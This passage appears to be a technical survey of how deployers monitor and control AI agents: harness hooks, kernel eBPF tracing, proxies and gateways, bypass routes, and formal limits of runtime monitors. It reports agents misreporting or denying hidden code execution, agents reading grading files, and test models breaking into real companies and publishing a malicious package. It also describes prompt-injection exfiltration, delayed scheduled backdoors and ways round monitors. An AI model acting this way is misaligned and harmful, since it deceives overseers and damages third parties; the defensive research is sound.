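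Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, they completed between one and five fewer, depending on the model. On 20 Toolathlon tasks with four models, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures came from policies based on wrong guesses about data, such as one written for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". AgentDojo may overstate how well defences that plan ahead perform, since its tasks seldom require a change of plan. Toolathlon's longer tasks are a better test of such defences.

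Delay is a bigger problem. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the averages were 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without it. Checks by ordinary code took less than a millisecond each, so nearly all the extra time came from writing policies. A shop with thousands of similar refunds might avoid most of the delay by reusing a policy, which the researchers suggest but didn't test.

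Sapien also trusts the person making the request. In the refund example, that person is a customer who may ask for more than the shop owes her, so the shop would have to generate the policy from its own instructions to the agent and treat the ticket as untrusted data. Vague instructions will produce a broad policy.

Finally, Sapien works best with narrow tools. A payment tool's arguments show what a call will do, but the argument of a tool that runs Python can be any program. For this reason, the researchers did not give any agent in the Toolathlon tests a general Python tool. The shop's agent uses such a tool to run its script in step 3.

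### What a script does after it starts

When an agent runs a script, the harness handles it as one tool call, while the operating system receives a series of requests, known as system calls, to open files, start programs and connect to other computers. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single tool call can hide an attack. In its example, an attacker adds a line to the instructions that an agent follows when checking citations, telling it to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then performs the expected check. The agent's trace shows one command that finished successfully, but the system calls show a program opening a private key and then connecting to the server.

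*AgentSight*, an open-source tool by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, links records of this kind to what the model wrote. It uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that lets an administrator run small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. It works as follows:

1. Probes in the kernel record when the agent or any program it started opens a file, launches another program or makes a connection. The kernel discards events from unrelated programs.
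2. Other probes sit on the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic. They copy the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the model's replies just after decryption. An egress proxy needs its own certificate to read this traffic, but AgentSight doesn't.
3. AgentSight matches each reply from the model with the events that followed. It looks for programs descended from the agent, events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and file names, addresses or commands that appear in both.
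4. A second language model reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming jobs, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. The jobs took 0.4 to 4.9 percent longer with AgentSight, or 2.9 percent on average.

The AgentSight paper also describes three cases. In the first, an agent building a program followed a link to a page with hidden instructions and sent a file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In the second, an agent kept repeating a failed web search with the same wrong arguments. In the third, six programming agents delayed one another by locking files. The tool's developers chose these demonstrations, which don't measure how often AgentSight misses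 attacks or raises false alarms. AgentSight reported the theft of the user list but did nothing to stop it.

### Delayed actions, and later tests

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, repeated the timing test with a newer version of Claude Code and three jobs of their own. AgentSight slowed these jobs by 1.7 to 4.5 percent, again averaging 2.9 percent. This confirmation is useful because the researchers were promoting a rival tool.

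Their criticism concerns delayed actions. Suppose an attacker persuades an agent to write a script that gives the attacker remote control, and to schedule it to run every hour. An hour later, the computer's scheduler starts the script. The scheduler's process isn't descended from the agent's, and AgentSight's time window has closed, so the connection to the attacker looks like an unrelated event.

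AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model. The kernel passes a program's label to the programs it starts and the files it writes, and then to any program that later opens those files. In their test, Bao and colleagues used the labels to trace the scheduled attack to the request that caused it, and to trace a command in one session to an instruction that another session had left in a file. The labels increased the slowdown to between 4.5 and 8 percent.

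The evidence for accuracy is still thin. Bao and colleagues tested two attacks, and they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. They infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, and they list a direct comparison as future work.

AgentSpy's fixed rules, such as one against opening private keys, detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. Bühler and colleagues also examined ordinary tasks in which the agent passed every test in all three attempts. In 18 percent of these tasks, the system records showed work unrelated to the task, and in 7 percent the agent had read the files used for grading. A deployer who looked only at the test results would have missed both. AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated machine and lets attacks finish, so it suits testing before deployment better than protecting a live system.

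Whether a kernel monitor can prevent an action depends on the type of probe. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that Linux security hooks run before a sensitive operation completes and can refuse it, while the kernel probe types that AgentSight uses can only observe. The paper builds its policy checker around this distinction. *ActPlane* (2026) uses both types. It blocks some operations in advance, ends the program after others, and tells the model why through the harness's hooks.

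### Who writes the record

One weakness of harness records is that the software being monitored writes them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, contrast this with an operating system, where a program can't change the log of its own actions. They tested three widely used programming agents, and all three accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a genuine message from the user. A fault or an intruder in the harness can therefore disable a check and also corrupt the evidence of what followed.

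The model's own reports are even less reliable. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders where a planted file replaced a software module and ran hidden code. The code ran in 62 trials, but only 13 of the agents' final reports mentioned the problem, and 3 of those denied that the code had run. In one of those three trials, independent logs had recorded 19 executions. A harness's trace is better evidence because ordinary code writes it as each call happens. Sending each entry straight to another machine would also make it harder for an intruder to rewrite earlier entries.

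Kernel records can be reliable even if the harness misreports the agent's actions, but only while the deployer controls the machine. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes another eBPF monitor, assumes that the kernel, the eBPF system and the privileged program that loads the monitor are trustworthy. An agent that gained administrator rights could break that assumption, so the AgentSight paper goes too far in calling these boundaries "tamper-proof".

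Kernel events are also hard to interpret. A program that opens a customer file produces the same event whether it is doing its job or stealing data. Reading the model's messages helps, but AgentSight relies on another language model to interpret them, and text planted by an attacker might mislead that model too. *ContractWarden* (2026) treats policies in the agent's own software as a complement to a kernel monitor because policies there can use more information about what an action means. The shop could use a hook to check the refund and kernel rules for simpler tasks, such as keeping scripts away from its passwords.

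Each new harness takes more work because its hooks have their own names and formats, and Sapien needs a connection to each of its three points. OpenTelemetry may eventually give records a common format, but that wouldn't give deployers a common way to block calls. Kernel probes need fewer changes, although Bao and colleagues note that a tool like theirs has to find the right encryption functions for each agent.

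A deployer can't monitor an agent from the inside if the agent runs in someone else's software, however much work it does. If the shop's help desk company supplied its own support agent, the shop couldn't attach hooks to the harness or watch the host. It could ask the company for traces, but it would then be relying on the company's account of its own agent.

### Compared with the deployer's own proxy

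A proxy that the shop runs has much in common with these methods. The same staff can write the rules and read the logs, and no outside company has to hold a copy of the logs. Both a hook and a proxy can block a refund before the payment company receives it.

| | Harness hooks and traces | Kernel monitor | Deployer's proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | Available in the conversation | Available if it reads the model's traffic | Available if the harness sends it |
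| Effects on the agent's machine | What tools report | Programs, files and connections | Usually none |
| Independence from the agent's code | Low | Higher, but on the same machine | Higher still on a separate machine |

The easiest difference to remove is in access to the user's request. Sapien's checks need the request, the proposed calls and their results, and a harness could send all of these to a proxy. In the Toolathlon tests, a proxy intercepted the calls, and interception and logging added roughly 15 to 45 milliseconds to each check.

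It is harder to give the proxy information about local effects. The proxy could receive a copy of the shop's script, but the text doesn't always show which files the script will open, and the proxy gets no request when the script opens them. The proxy has the advantage, however, if the agent takes over its own machine. The agent could switch off the kernel monitor and alter the harness's logs, but a proxy on another machine would still have its record of the refund and could refuse the next one.

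## Which actions pass through the proxy and which do not

A proxy can record only the requests that reach it, though its advocates sometimes promise more. Snowflake, a software company, argues for such products in *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026), which lists the "full agent trajectory" as the content of a gateway's audit log. We can check this claim against the eight steps of the refund.

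### The refund, monitor by monitor

The result depends on how the shop has set up its systems. Assume the following:

- The harness, one local tool server and the sandbox run on a Linux machine that the shop controls. The sandbox shares that machine's kernel, and the script makes no network connections.
- All the remote MCP servers (help desk, payments and email) are behind the shop's gateway.
- The order look-up is a plain web request. The shop's agent and the courier's agent exchange messages over the web without MCP.
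- The egress proxy can decrypt every request that leaves the machine. The shop has told it to forward the conversation between the harness and the model without reading it.
- The kernel monitor records programs, files and connections, but doesn't read messages.
- The model runs at an outside provider, and the harness reports every result to it accurately and in full.
- The customer database runs on another company's servers. The email company notifies it directly when a message goes out.

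Each column shows what one monitor could record if the shop used it alone.

| Step | Network MCP gateway | Local wrapper | Decrypting egress proxy | Kernel tracing | Model provider | Receiving service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the ticket | Call and reply | No | Call and reply | Connection | Call and reported result | Call and reply |
| 2. Look up the order | No | No | Request and reply | Connection | Call and reported result | Request and reply |
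| 3. Run the script | No | No | No | Programs and files | Script and reported output | None involved |
| 4. Write the note | No | Call and reply | No | File written | Call and reported result | None involved |
| 5. Search the web | No | No | No | No | Search and results | A request from the provider |
| 6. Ask the courier's agent | No | No | Message and reply | Connection | Message and reported reply | Message, reply and the agent's own work |
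| 7. Issue the refund | Call and reply | No | Call and reply | Connection | Call and reported result | Call, reply and payment |
| 8. Send the email | Call and reply | No | Call and reply | Connection | Call and reported result | Call, reply and delivery |
| Account closure after step 8 | No | No | No | No | No | The change itself |

The gateway records steps 1 and 7 and the email in step 8. A local wrapper also records step 4, and an egress proxy records step 2 and the message in step 6. An organization that ran all three would still have no record of which files the script opened or what the provider searched for.

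Only three of the eight steps pass through the gateway, but they include step 7, the only one that moves money. The gateway can read the amount and refuse the call. The other two, steps 2 and 5, only fetch information. A shop that mainly worries about losing money could reasonably start with a gateway alone.

The account closure is harder to excuse, because the shop may lose a customer. The gateway's log would show an email that went out successfully. The shop would learn about the closure from the database's log, or from the customer when she complained.

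The provider's column has the most entries, but nearly all of them depend on what the harness reports. The shop could get the same information by letting the egress proxy read the conversation with the model. The proxy could then read the script before it ran, but it would also hold a copy of every customer's complaint, which some deployers will not want.

### Work on the agent's own machine

Step 4 never reaches the gateway because the harness and the tool server exchange text on the same machine. Kovrr's *Inside the Tool Call, and Who Can See It* (2026), an article by a vendor of monitoring software, explains that this exchange produces no network traffic, so moving the gateway doesn't help. Kovrr considers a gateway the strongest control for remote tools but useless for local ones.

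An operator can find local servers in the harness's settings, where a local server's entry gives a command to run and a remote server's gives an address. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) shows how NextChat, a chat application, reads a settings file to find its servers and then calls their tools without an approval step. The operator may have to read more than one file. Canale and Soulis point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) that many programs also read settings stored in individual project folders, and their detector misses servers declared there.

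Some servers do part of their work on the machine and part through an outside service. *AgentX* (2025) calls these servers "local-remote". If the shop's note-taking tool also saved a copy to cloud storage, an egress proxy would record the upload but not the tool call that caused it. A local wrapper or the harness's trace would record the call.

The script in step 3 doesn't need a tool server. In the example, kernel tracing can record what the script does only because the sandbox shares the machine's kernel, which many operators deliberately avoid. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes two stronger kinds of sandbox for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the script and the real one, and Kata Containers gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

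gVisor and a virtual machine both protect the host better than an ordinary container does. But a monitor in the host's kernel would then record requests from gVisor or the virtual machine instead of the script's own. Canale and Soulis found a similar gap on Windows, where their detector missed agents running in WSL 2, a Linux environment inside Windows. To see the script's requests, the operator needs a monitor inside the sandbox or a log from the sandbox software. If another company hosts the sandbox, that company has to supply the record.

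### Work on other companies' machines

In step 5, the provider runs the search, so the shop's machine sends nothing to the courier's website. The shop can find such tools by checking the list of tools it offers the model with each request. A tool runs at the provider if the harness has no code for it and no server to call for it.

The provider's log can fill this gap. According to Kovrr, the major providers' business plans make these records available through an administrative interface. The records are subject to the provider's retention terms.

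An agent can also run entirely in a provider's cloud. Canale and Soulis cite GitHub's cloud coding agent, which edits files and runs tests in GitHub's environment and leaves no trace on the user's laptop. Every step such an agent takes could look like step 5 to its deployer.

Step 6 leaves a smaller gap. The egress proxy can read the shop's question to the courier's agent and the reply that the parcel went back to a depot, but it can't record which files the courier's agent searched or whether it changed any. If that agent treated the question as a complaint and cancelled a second delivery attempt, the shop's records would contain only the reply about the depot. The courier has the full trace, and the shop can get it only if the courier agrees to share it. An operator can check for this gap by listing every outside agent its own agents contact and asking what each one can change.

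### Requests the proxy receives but cannot fully read

If the payment company offered no MCP server, the shop might let its agent use the company's website through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The harness would carry out instructions such as clicking a particular point on the screen, and the refund amount would be on the page. An MCP gateway would receive nothing, or only the click if a remote tool server controlled the browser. An egress proxy would receive the web form, but without a tool name and with whatever field names the website's programmers chose.

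Browser traffic from agents mixes with traffic from employees. Canale and Soulis left browsers out of their analysis of network connections because ordinary use of AI websites would have added too many irrelevant results. To find where agents could act through a browser without passing through the proxy, an operator can check which agents have a browser and which accounts it is logged in to. The harness can keep screenshots of what the agent does there, and if the agent issues a refund, the payment company's log will show it.

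A proxy that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it can usually record the destination, the time and the amount of data, but not the contents, such as whether a refund was for $48 or $480. Often the traffic stays encrypted because the operator has exempted programs that reject the proxy's certificate, and the list of exemptions identifies traffic the proxy can't read.

Even the destination is becoming harder to read. Canale and Soulis point to Encrypted Client Hello, an internet standard published in March 2026, which encrypts the name of the server a program is contacting. The server's address and the earlier look-up of its name may still reveal it. They also cite research that infers information from the size and timing of encrypted messages, including a system that identified, with an F1 score of 0.866, which agent had produced some traffic. This could help a company discover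 an agent it didn't know it had, but it wouldn't reveal the arguments of a call. To see those, the operator needs the receiving service's log, or probes on the agent's encryption functions like the ones AgentSight uses.

A streamed response arrives in pieces. The proxy can hold the pieces until it has checked the whole reply, which delays the agent, or forward them as they arrive, which means the agent may act on the beginning before the proxy has checked the end. If the courier's agent streamed its reply and a customer's phone number was split across two pieces, a filter that checked each piece separately would miss it. MCP streams are easier to handle because each item is a complete message, so a gateway can let progress reports through and hold the final result.

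Even when the proxy checks a long reply in full, the log may keep only part of it, because logging software often cuts off text at a fixed length. Kovrr notes that a shortened record proves only that something came back. An operator can test for this by sending a long reply through the proxy and comparing the stored copy with the original. If text is missing, the harness's trace or the service's own copy may have it.

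### Effects after the call has ended

No change to the proxy would reveal the account closure. The email call had already succeeded when the rule ran, and the notification that triggered the rule went from the email company to the database without passing through the agent's machine. The same thing can happen whenever an agent writes to a system and other software responds to the change. A changed stock level might trigger an order to a supplier overnight, or a new file might start a scheduled report.

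The operator can look for these effects before putting the agent to work by listing the rules, scheduled jobs and automatic notifications in every system the agent can change. Afterwards, the operator has to get the record from the system where the effect happened. The database's log might record only that a rule closed the account, so someone would have to match the log entry's time and customer number to the email. This would be much easier if the email company passed on an identifier from the original call.

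### What complete mediation requires

A proxy can miss even actions that go to an outside service if the agent can reach the service directly. Using MCP doesn't prevent this. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes MCP as a layer that lets systems work together, not a complete solution for governing them, and recommends explicit controls in the host application.

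A deployer can close the direct routes in three ways.

Podala Narasimha's design blocks all traffic to and from the agents' part of the network by default. The operator then allows the agents to reach DNS, the gateway and the model provider. The rules identify outside services by domain name because their IP addresses change. Sandboxes for scripts normally get no outside access.

If the shop adopted this design, step 2 would fail on the first day because the order look-up doesn't use the gateway. The shop would then have to put the order system behind the proxy or make an exception. Either way, it would learn about the route, because people notice a broken tool sooner than a missing log entry. The web search in step 5 would keep working, because the model provider runs the search and the agent still needs to reach the provider. The shop would have to turn off web search separately.

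Only the proxy should have valid credentials, so that an agent that can reach the payment company still can't issue a refund on its own. In Podala Narasimha's design, tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested a similar working system in which agents queried hotel records and only the MCP server had the database password. In one version, the server's tool description left out the argument that chooses a hotel, and the server refused any call that included it. Antigravity's command-line program had no setting for MCP servers in a single session, so the researchers tested Google's Gemini through an ordinary command line instead.

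**Outside systems can be set to accept requests only from the proxy.** Racioppi's tool servers do this with certificates. Podala Narasimha adds rules to the server that carries out every change to a Kubernetes cluster. They prevent agents' accounts from deleting running programs or reducing the number of copies to zero. Because that server applies the rules itself, they still work if an agent contacts it directly with a stolen token. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well the whole design works or how much it slows agents down.

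For a request to go around the proxy, all of the following have to be true:

bypass = open route AND usable credential AND service accepts other senders

If a deployer makes any one of these conditions false without exception, the agent can't reach that service directly. Exceptions are common, so it helps to make the other two false as well. None of these measures affects the script in step 3, the note in step 4 or the account closure, because those actions don't go directly from the agent to an outside service.

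### Where the deployer lacks control

Each of these measures needs the cooperation of whoever runs the network or the service. The shop can block outbound traffic from its own servers. It has less control over an employee's laptop on a home network. Canale and Soulis note that a proxy receives that laptop's traffic only if the laptop runs software that sends it there. The shop can't impose its network rules on an agent that runs in another company's cloud.

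Even if the proxy holds the credentials, an agent can bypass it when an employee creates a new credential on the service's website and gives it to the agent, or when the service doesn't ask for one. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 91.8 percent had no OAuth, the usual standard for delegated logins. The researchers also counted 687 tools that could run system commands without any access control. Some of the servers without OAuth may have used another kind of login or offered only public information.

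The same study found that 41.6 percent of confirmed servers had disappeared by the next measurement, about 72 hours later. A company that approves outside servers by name would have to update its list often.

The operator of an outside service decides whether to accept requests only from the proxy, and a public website has to accept other visitors. Snowflake describes a June 2026 extension to MCP that may help by letting a company control, through its own login system, which MCP servers each employee may use. The company can then withdraw access in one place. The extension controls who can log in but not which route their requests take, and the payment company would also have to support it.

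### A boundary that did not exist

Deployers can also be wrong about controls they believe they have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left the machines connected without either company knowing.

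Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its own models on July 23, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, and the earliest incident was in April.

- In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
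- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into its systems.
- In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

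These models used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through an unknown software flaw. Blocking outbound traffic by default would have stopped all six runs early, provided the rule was actually in force on those machines. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests' logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck recommends blocking outbound traffic by default and logging every connection an agent attempts.

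The PyPI case also involved an indirect effect far more serious than a closed account. A proxy that allowed the upload would have recorded a single request, while the package ran on 15 machines that the proxy could not monitor.

An ordinary support agent is much less likely to cause this kind of damage, because Anthropic had told these models to attack and had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. The models broke in during six runs, but the connection may have been open in more. Any company that rents an environment for its agents could misunderstand what the environment is connected to. It can check by trying, from inside the environment, to reach a harmless address that should be blocked, before the agent starts and after every network change.

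The victims' own records didn't help much either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A receiving service may have the only complete record of what an agent did, but someone there still has to read it.

### How much agent traffic bypasses gateways

Nobody appears to have published a reliable measurement of the share of agent calls in ordinary organisations that go around a gateway. Most of the figures in circulation come from companies that sell products for finding or controlling agents, and they count something else:

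- **Installed servers.** Snyk, a security vendor that Canale and Soulis cite, examined nearly 10,000 developer environments. It found that 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Snyk also estimates, from its own customers, that security teams know about "roughly a third" of the AI software in their organisations.
- **Unapproved tools.** Reco, another security vendor, reports that 80 percent of the AI tools it detected had no oversight from the IT department, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*. Small and mid-size companies had about 414 unapproved AI tools for every 1,000 employees.
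- **Unmonitored agents.** MCPProxy's *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval* (2026) repeats a figure from Gravitee that 52.9 percent of agents are unmonitored or only partly monitored. Gravitee and MCPProxy are both vendors, and the figure comes from a survey.
- **Destinations.** dope.security's *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT* lists 56 common internet domains used for MCP, along with servers that the vendor thinks customers' IT teams almost certainly didn't know about.

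These figures make it plausible that a lot of agent activity is unmanaged, but they can't be used to calculate what share of traffic bypasses the gateway. An employee may install a tool and never use it, while one busy agent can make thousands of calls a day. An approved agent may also connect directly to a service, and an unapproved one may happen to use the gateway.

Reco analysed 500 MCP servers from a public software library and found that 82 percent could read and write local files and half could run system commands. A network gateway wouldn't record what those servers did locally, even if the calls to them passed through it.

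Public download figures are a poor measure of how often agents bypass the proxy. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download data. The figures count installations, not calls, and leave out servers that companies host remotely.

The companies that receive the calls have better numbers. Snowflake collected several from earnings reports in August 2026. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, said that calls to its MCP tools had grown 22-fold since the last quarter of 2025, and Atlassian reported growth of 400 percent in one quarter. Those companies can count the calls, but they may not know which ones came through a customer's gateway. The customer has the gateway's log, so the two together could measure the gap for one service:

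b = 1 − m/n

Here n is the number of agent requests in the service's log, m is the number of those also in the proxy's log, and b is the share of agent requests that bypassed the proxy. If the payment company listed 1,000 refunds by the shop's agents and the proxy had recorded 940 of them, b would be 6 percent. The agents would need their own accounts, because otherwise refunds issued by staff would count as bypassing the proxy. The shop would have to repeat the comparison for every service that matters.

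This method can't find an agent that uses an employee's account or contacts a service the shop has never heard of. To find those agents, the shop has to search its computers. Canale and Soulis built a Windows program, Agent Detector, that checks every hour for signs such as a connection to a known AI service from a program that also runs system commands. They tested it on one computer with 12 synthetic agents, and it found each one in most runs. However, an agent that was active only now and then appeared in about one scan in three. If the scans were independent, five in a row would all miss such an agent 13 percent of the time.

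A search also goes out of date, because agents leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs and tool servers, some of which call a model themselves. Canale and Soulis describe the number of unapproved items of this kind with a simple equation:

X_{t+1} = (1 − δ + σφ) X_t + ρA_t

In month t, there are X_t items and A_t employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of those employees adds ρ items a month, and the company removes a share δ of the items each month. A share φ of the items are themselves agents, and each of these creates σ new items a month. If σφ is greater than δ, X_t grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents.

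In one illustration, the company removes 5 percent of the items a month and σφ is 10 percent, where σ is the rate at which such items create more without a person involved, so the number of items keeps growing. If the company removes 15 percent instead, the number levels off at ten items per employee. The researchers chose these values to show how the equation behaves, and they know of no measurement of σ.

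## Whether actions alone show that something is wrong

Suppose the shop's agents can reach outside systems only through the proxy. The proxy can then read each refund request in full, including the order number, the amount and the card. It still may not be able to tell a refund that a customer is owed from one that she talked the agent into, because the two requests can be identical. Better software would help in some of these cases, but in others the actions don't contain the information a monitor needs. Computer scientists worked out part of the reason long before anyone built AI agents.

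### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch the steps of a running program and stop the program before it breaks the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way, and so does a proxy that allows or refuses tool calls. Here, a safety property is a rule that some definite bad thing never happens, and any violation of it can be identified at a particular step.

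Write σ for an execution, meaning the sequence of steps in one run, and S for the set of all executions a system can produce. A policy that this kind of monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each execution by itself. There is a test P such that the system obeys the policy exactly when P(σ) is true for every σ in S.
- Later steps can't repair a violation. If P is false for some opening steps τ, it is false for every execution that begins with τ. The monitor can't wait to find out whether the agent makes amends, because the run might end first.
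- A violation shows after a finite number of steps. If P(σ) is false, P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some i.

In one of his examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state meaning "nothing read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, in which it blocks any attempt to send. A proxy that keeps a running total of refunds to each card works the same way. The shop's Cedar rule doesn't keep this kind of history, so it uses only a small part of what the theorem allows.

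*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's earlier actions can matter. In its experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-30B could share items from a user's calendar, but the user had consented to only a limited total amount of disclosure. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was permitted on its own. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size of the benefit depends on the model.

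A rule about an agent's past steps is only as reliable as the monitor's knowledge of each step. Schneider points out that his example works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message. *Tether* (2026) gives a modern example, a rule against uploading a file that the agent copied from a protected one. The rule is exact if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but only approximate if the agent has a general command line, because each event is then a line of text that could copy a file in many ways. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) adds that rules relating one step to another often depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write. For example, if a refund must match the amount in a ticket, whoever wrote the ticket has some influence over what the rule allows.

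Some reasonable policies can't be enforced by stopping an agent. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, the shop's proxy can stop the agent from closing a ticket before it has paid a refund, but it can't make the agent pay the refund. The proxy also can't enforce a promise to pay within five days, because time keeps passing while the agent is stopped.

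Proxies that edit requests and replies can enforce somewhat more policies. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) summarises research since Schneider, including a proof that monitors able to suppress and insert actions can enforce a larger class of policies. These monitors still judge one run at a time, which prevents them from enforcing some policies.

### A leak that takes two runs to find

Noninterference requires that secrets have no effect on what an observer can see. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) traces it to work by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982 and defines it by comparing runs. Two runs whose inputs differ only in the secrets must look the same to the observer.

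Pandey and colleagues use the example of a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when she is free or busy, but not why she is busy. Here are two possible runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Why another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

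Both offers are proper because both slots are free. But if the assistant consistently behaves this way, a colleague who knows the pattern can tell from the offer whether the user has an interview.

No test of single runs can express this policy. Suppose a test P could. An assistant that could only produce run A would reveal nothing, because its offer would never vary, so P has to accept run A. P has to accept run B for the same reason. But then P accepts every run of an assistant that can produce both A and B, and that assistant leaks the secret. Noninterference therefore fails the first of the three conditions above. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave a general account of policies like this, which apply to sets of runs and can't be reduced to a test of each run.

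Pandey and colleagues adapt the idea to agents that may disclose some of what they know. For any two runs t and t′, their policy requires that

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the task and any other non-sensitive input, and hi(t) is the sensitive information the agent may read. The function D picks out the part of that information the agent may reveal, which in the example is whether each slot is free. obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the details relevant to the policy, such as which slot the agent offered. This definition implies that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation, whatever software or model it uses. A monitor could block every message sent after the assistant has read the reasons, but that would also stop honest offers.

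The researchers also showed the example to nine language models acting as judges, in ten variations with three repetitions each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never objected to the leaking runs. The ninth objected to 3 of 30 leaking runs and 1 of 30 harmless ones. When the researchers gave the same models both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 cases and the other, Llama-4-Maverick, in 17. All nine had blocked an obvious violation every time, so they weren't simply lenient. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) similarly concludes that detecting such failures depends on what the monitor receives and how many times it can replay a task, not on how capable it is.

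A proxy in live use has only one run, because the user has only one calendar. To make the comparison, someone has to run the assistant again with a different reason for the busy slot. Language models' outputs also vary by chance, so the tester needs many runs to get even a statistical answer. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 trials, which puts the rate below 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but only because a program counted a word whose phrasing happened to differ. The evidence so far shows a gap in what monitors can detect, but not that agents often leak information through it.

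Preventing this is easier than detecting it. A proxy that edits replies can remove the reasons from the calendar before the assistant reads them, so the assistant's offer can't depend on them. But this works only if the agent can't learn the hidden field's value from anything else. In Millstone's tests, record counts revealed a hidden field because they changed with its value, which is a failure of noninterference.

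The four email addresses that his agents reconstructed are a different problem, because the agents guessed them from a visible name and the company's usual address format. They would have made the same guesses whatever the hidden addresses were, so even perfect noninterference would not have prevented this.

### How many alerts are real

In practice, operators accept some false alarms, and how many they get depends heavily on how rare bad sessions are. Suppose an organisation's agents run 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are bad, and its monitor detects 90 percent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

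- The monitor flags 9 of the 10 bad sessions.
- It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless sessions.

The operator receives about 109 alerts, and 9 of them are real. The share of alerts that are real is called precision. If π is the share of sessions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With these figures, precision is about 8 percent. Catching all ten bad sessions would raise it only to 9 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent. An operator with a small review team therefore gains much more from fewer false alarms than from better detection, although the harm from a missed attack may still justify a sensitive monitor.

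The same monitor would have a much higher precision, 99 percent, in a benchmark where half the sessions were harmful. For that reason, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid scores that depend on the proportion of harmful sessions. They report the share of harmful sessions a monitor catches while it flags fewer than 10 percent of harmless ones. This allows a fair comparison between monitors, but the limit is generous, since a monitor just under it could produce nearly 1,000 false alarms in the example above.

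Snowflake has published a count from real work. Its detector reads an agent's whole session, including the user's request, the agent's plan, the tool calls and their results. The company's staff reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in internal data:

| Result of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
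| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was 3.4 percent counting only confirmed cases. If every candidate and unresolved session were also bad, it would be 8 percent, about the same as in the invented example.

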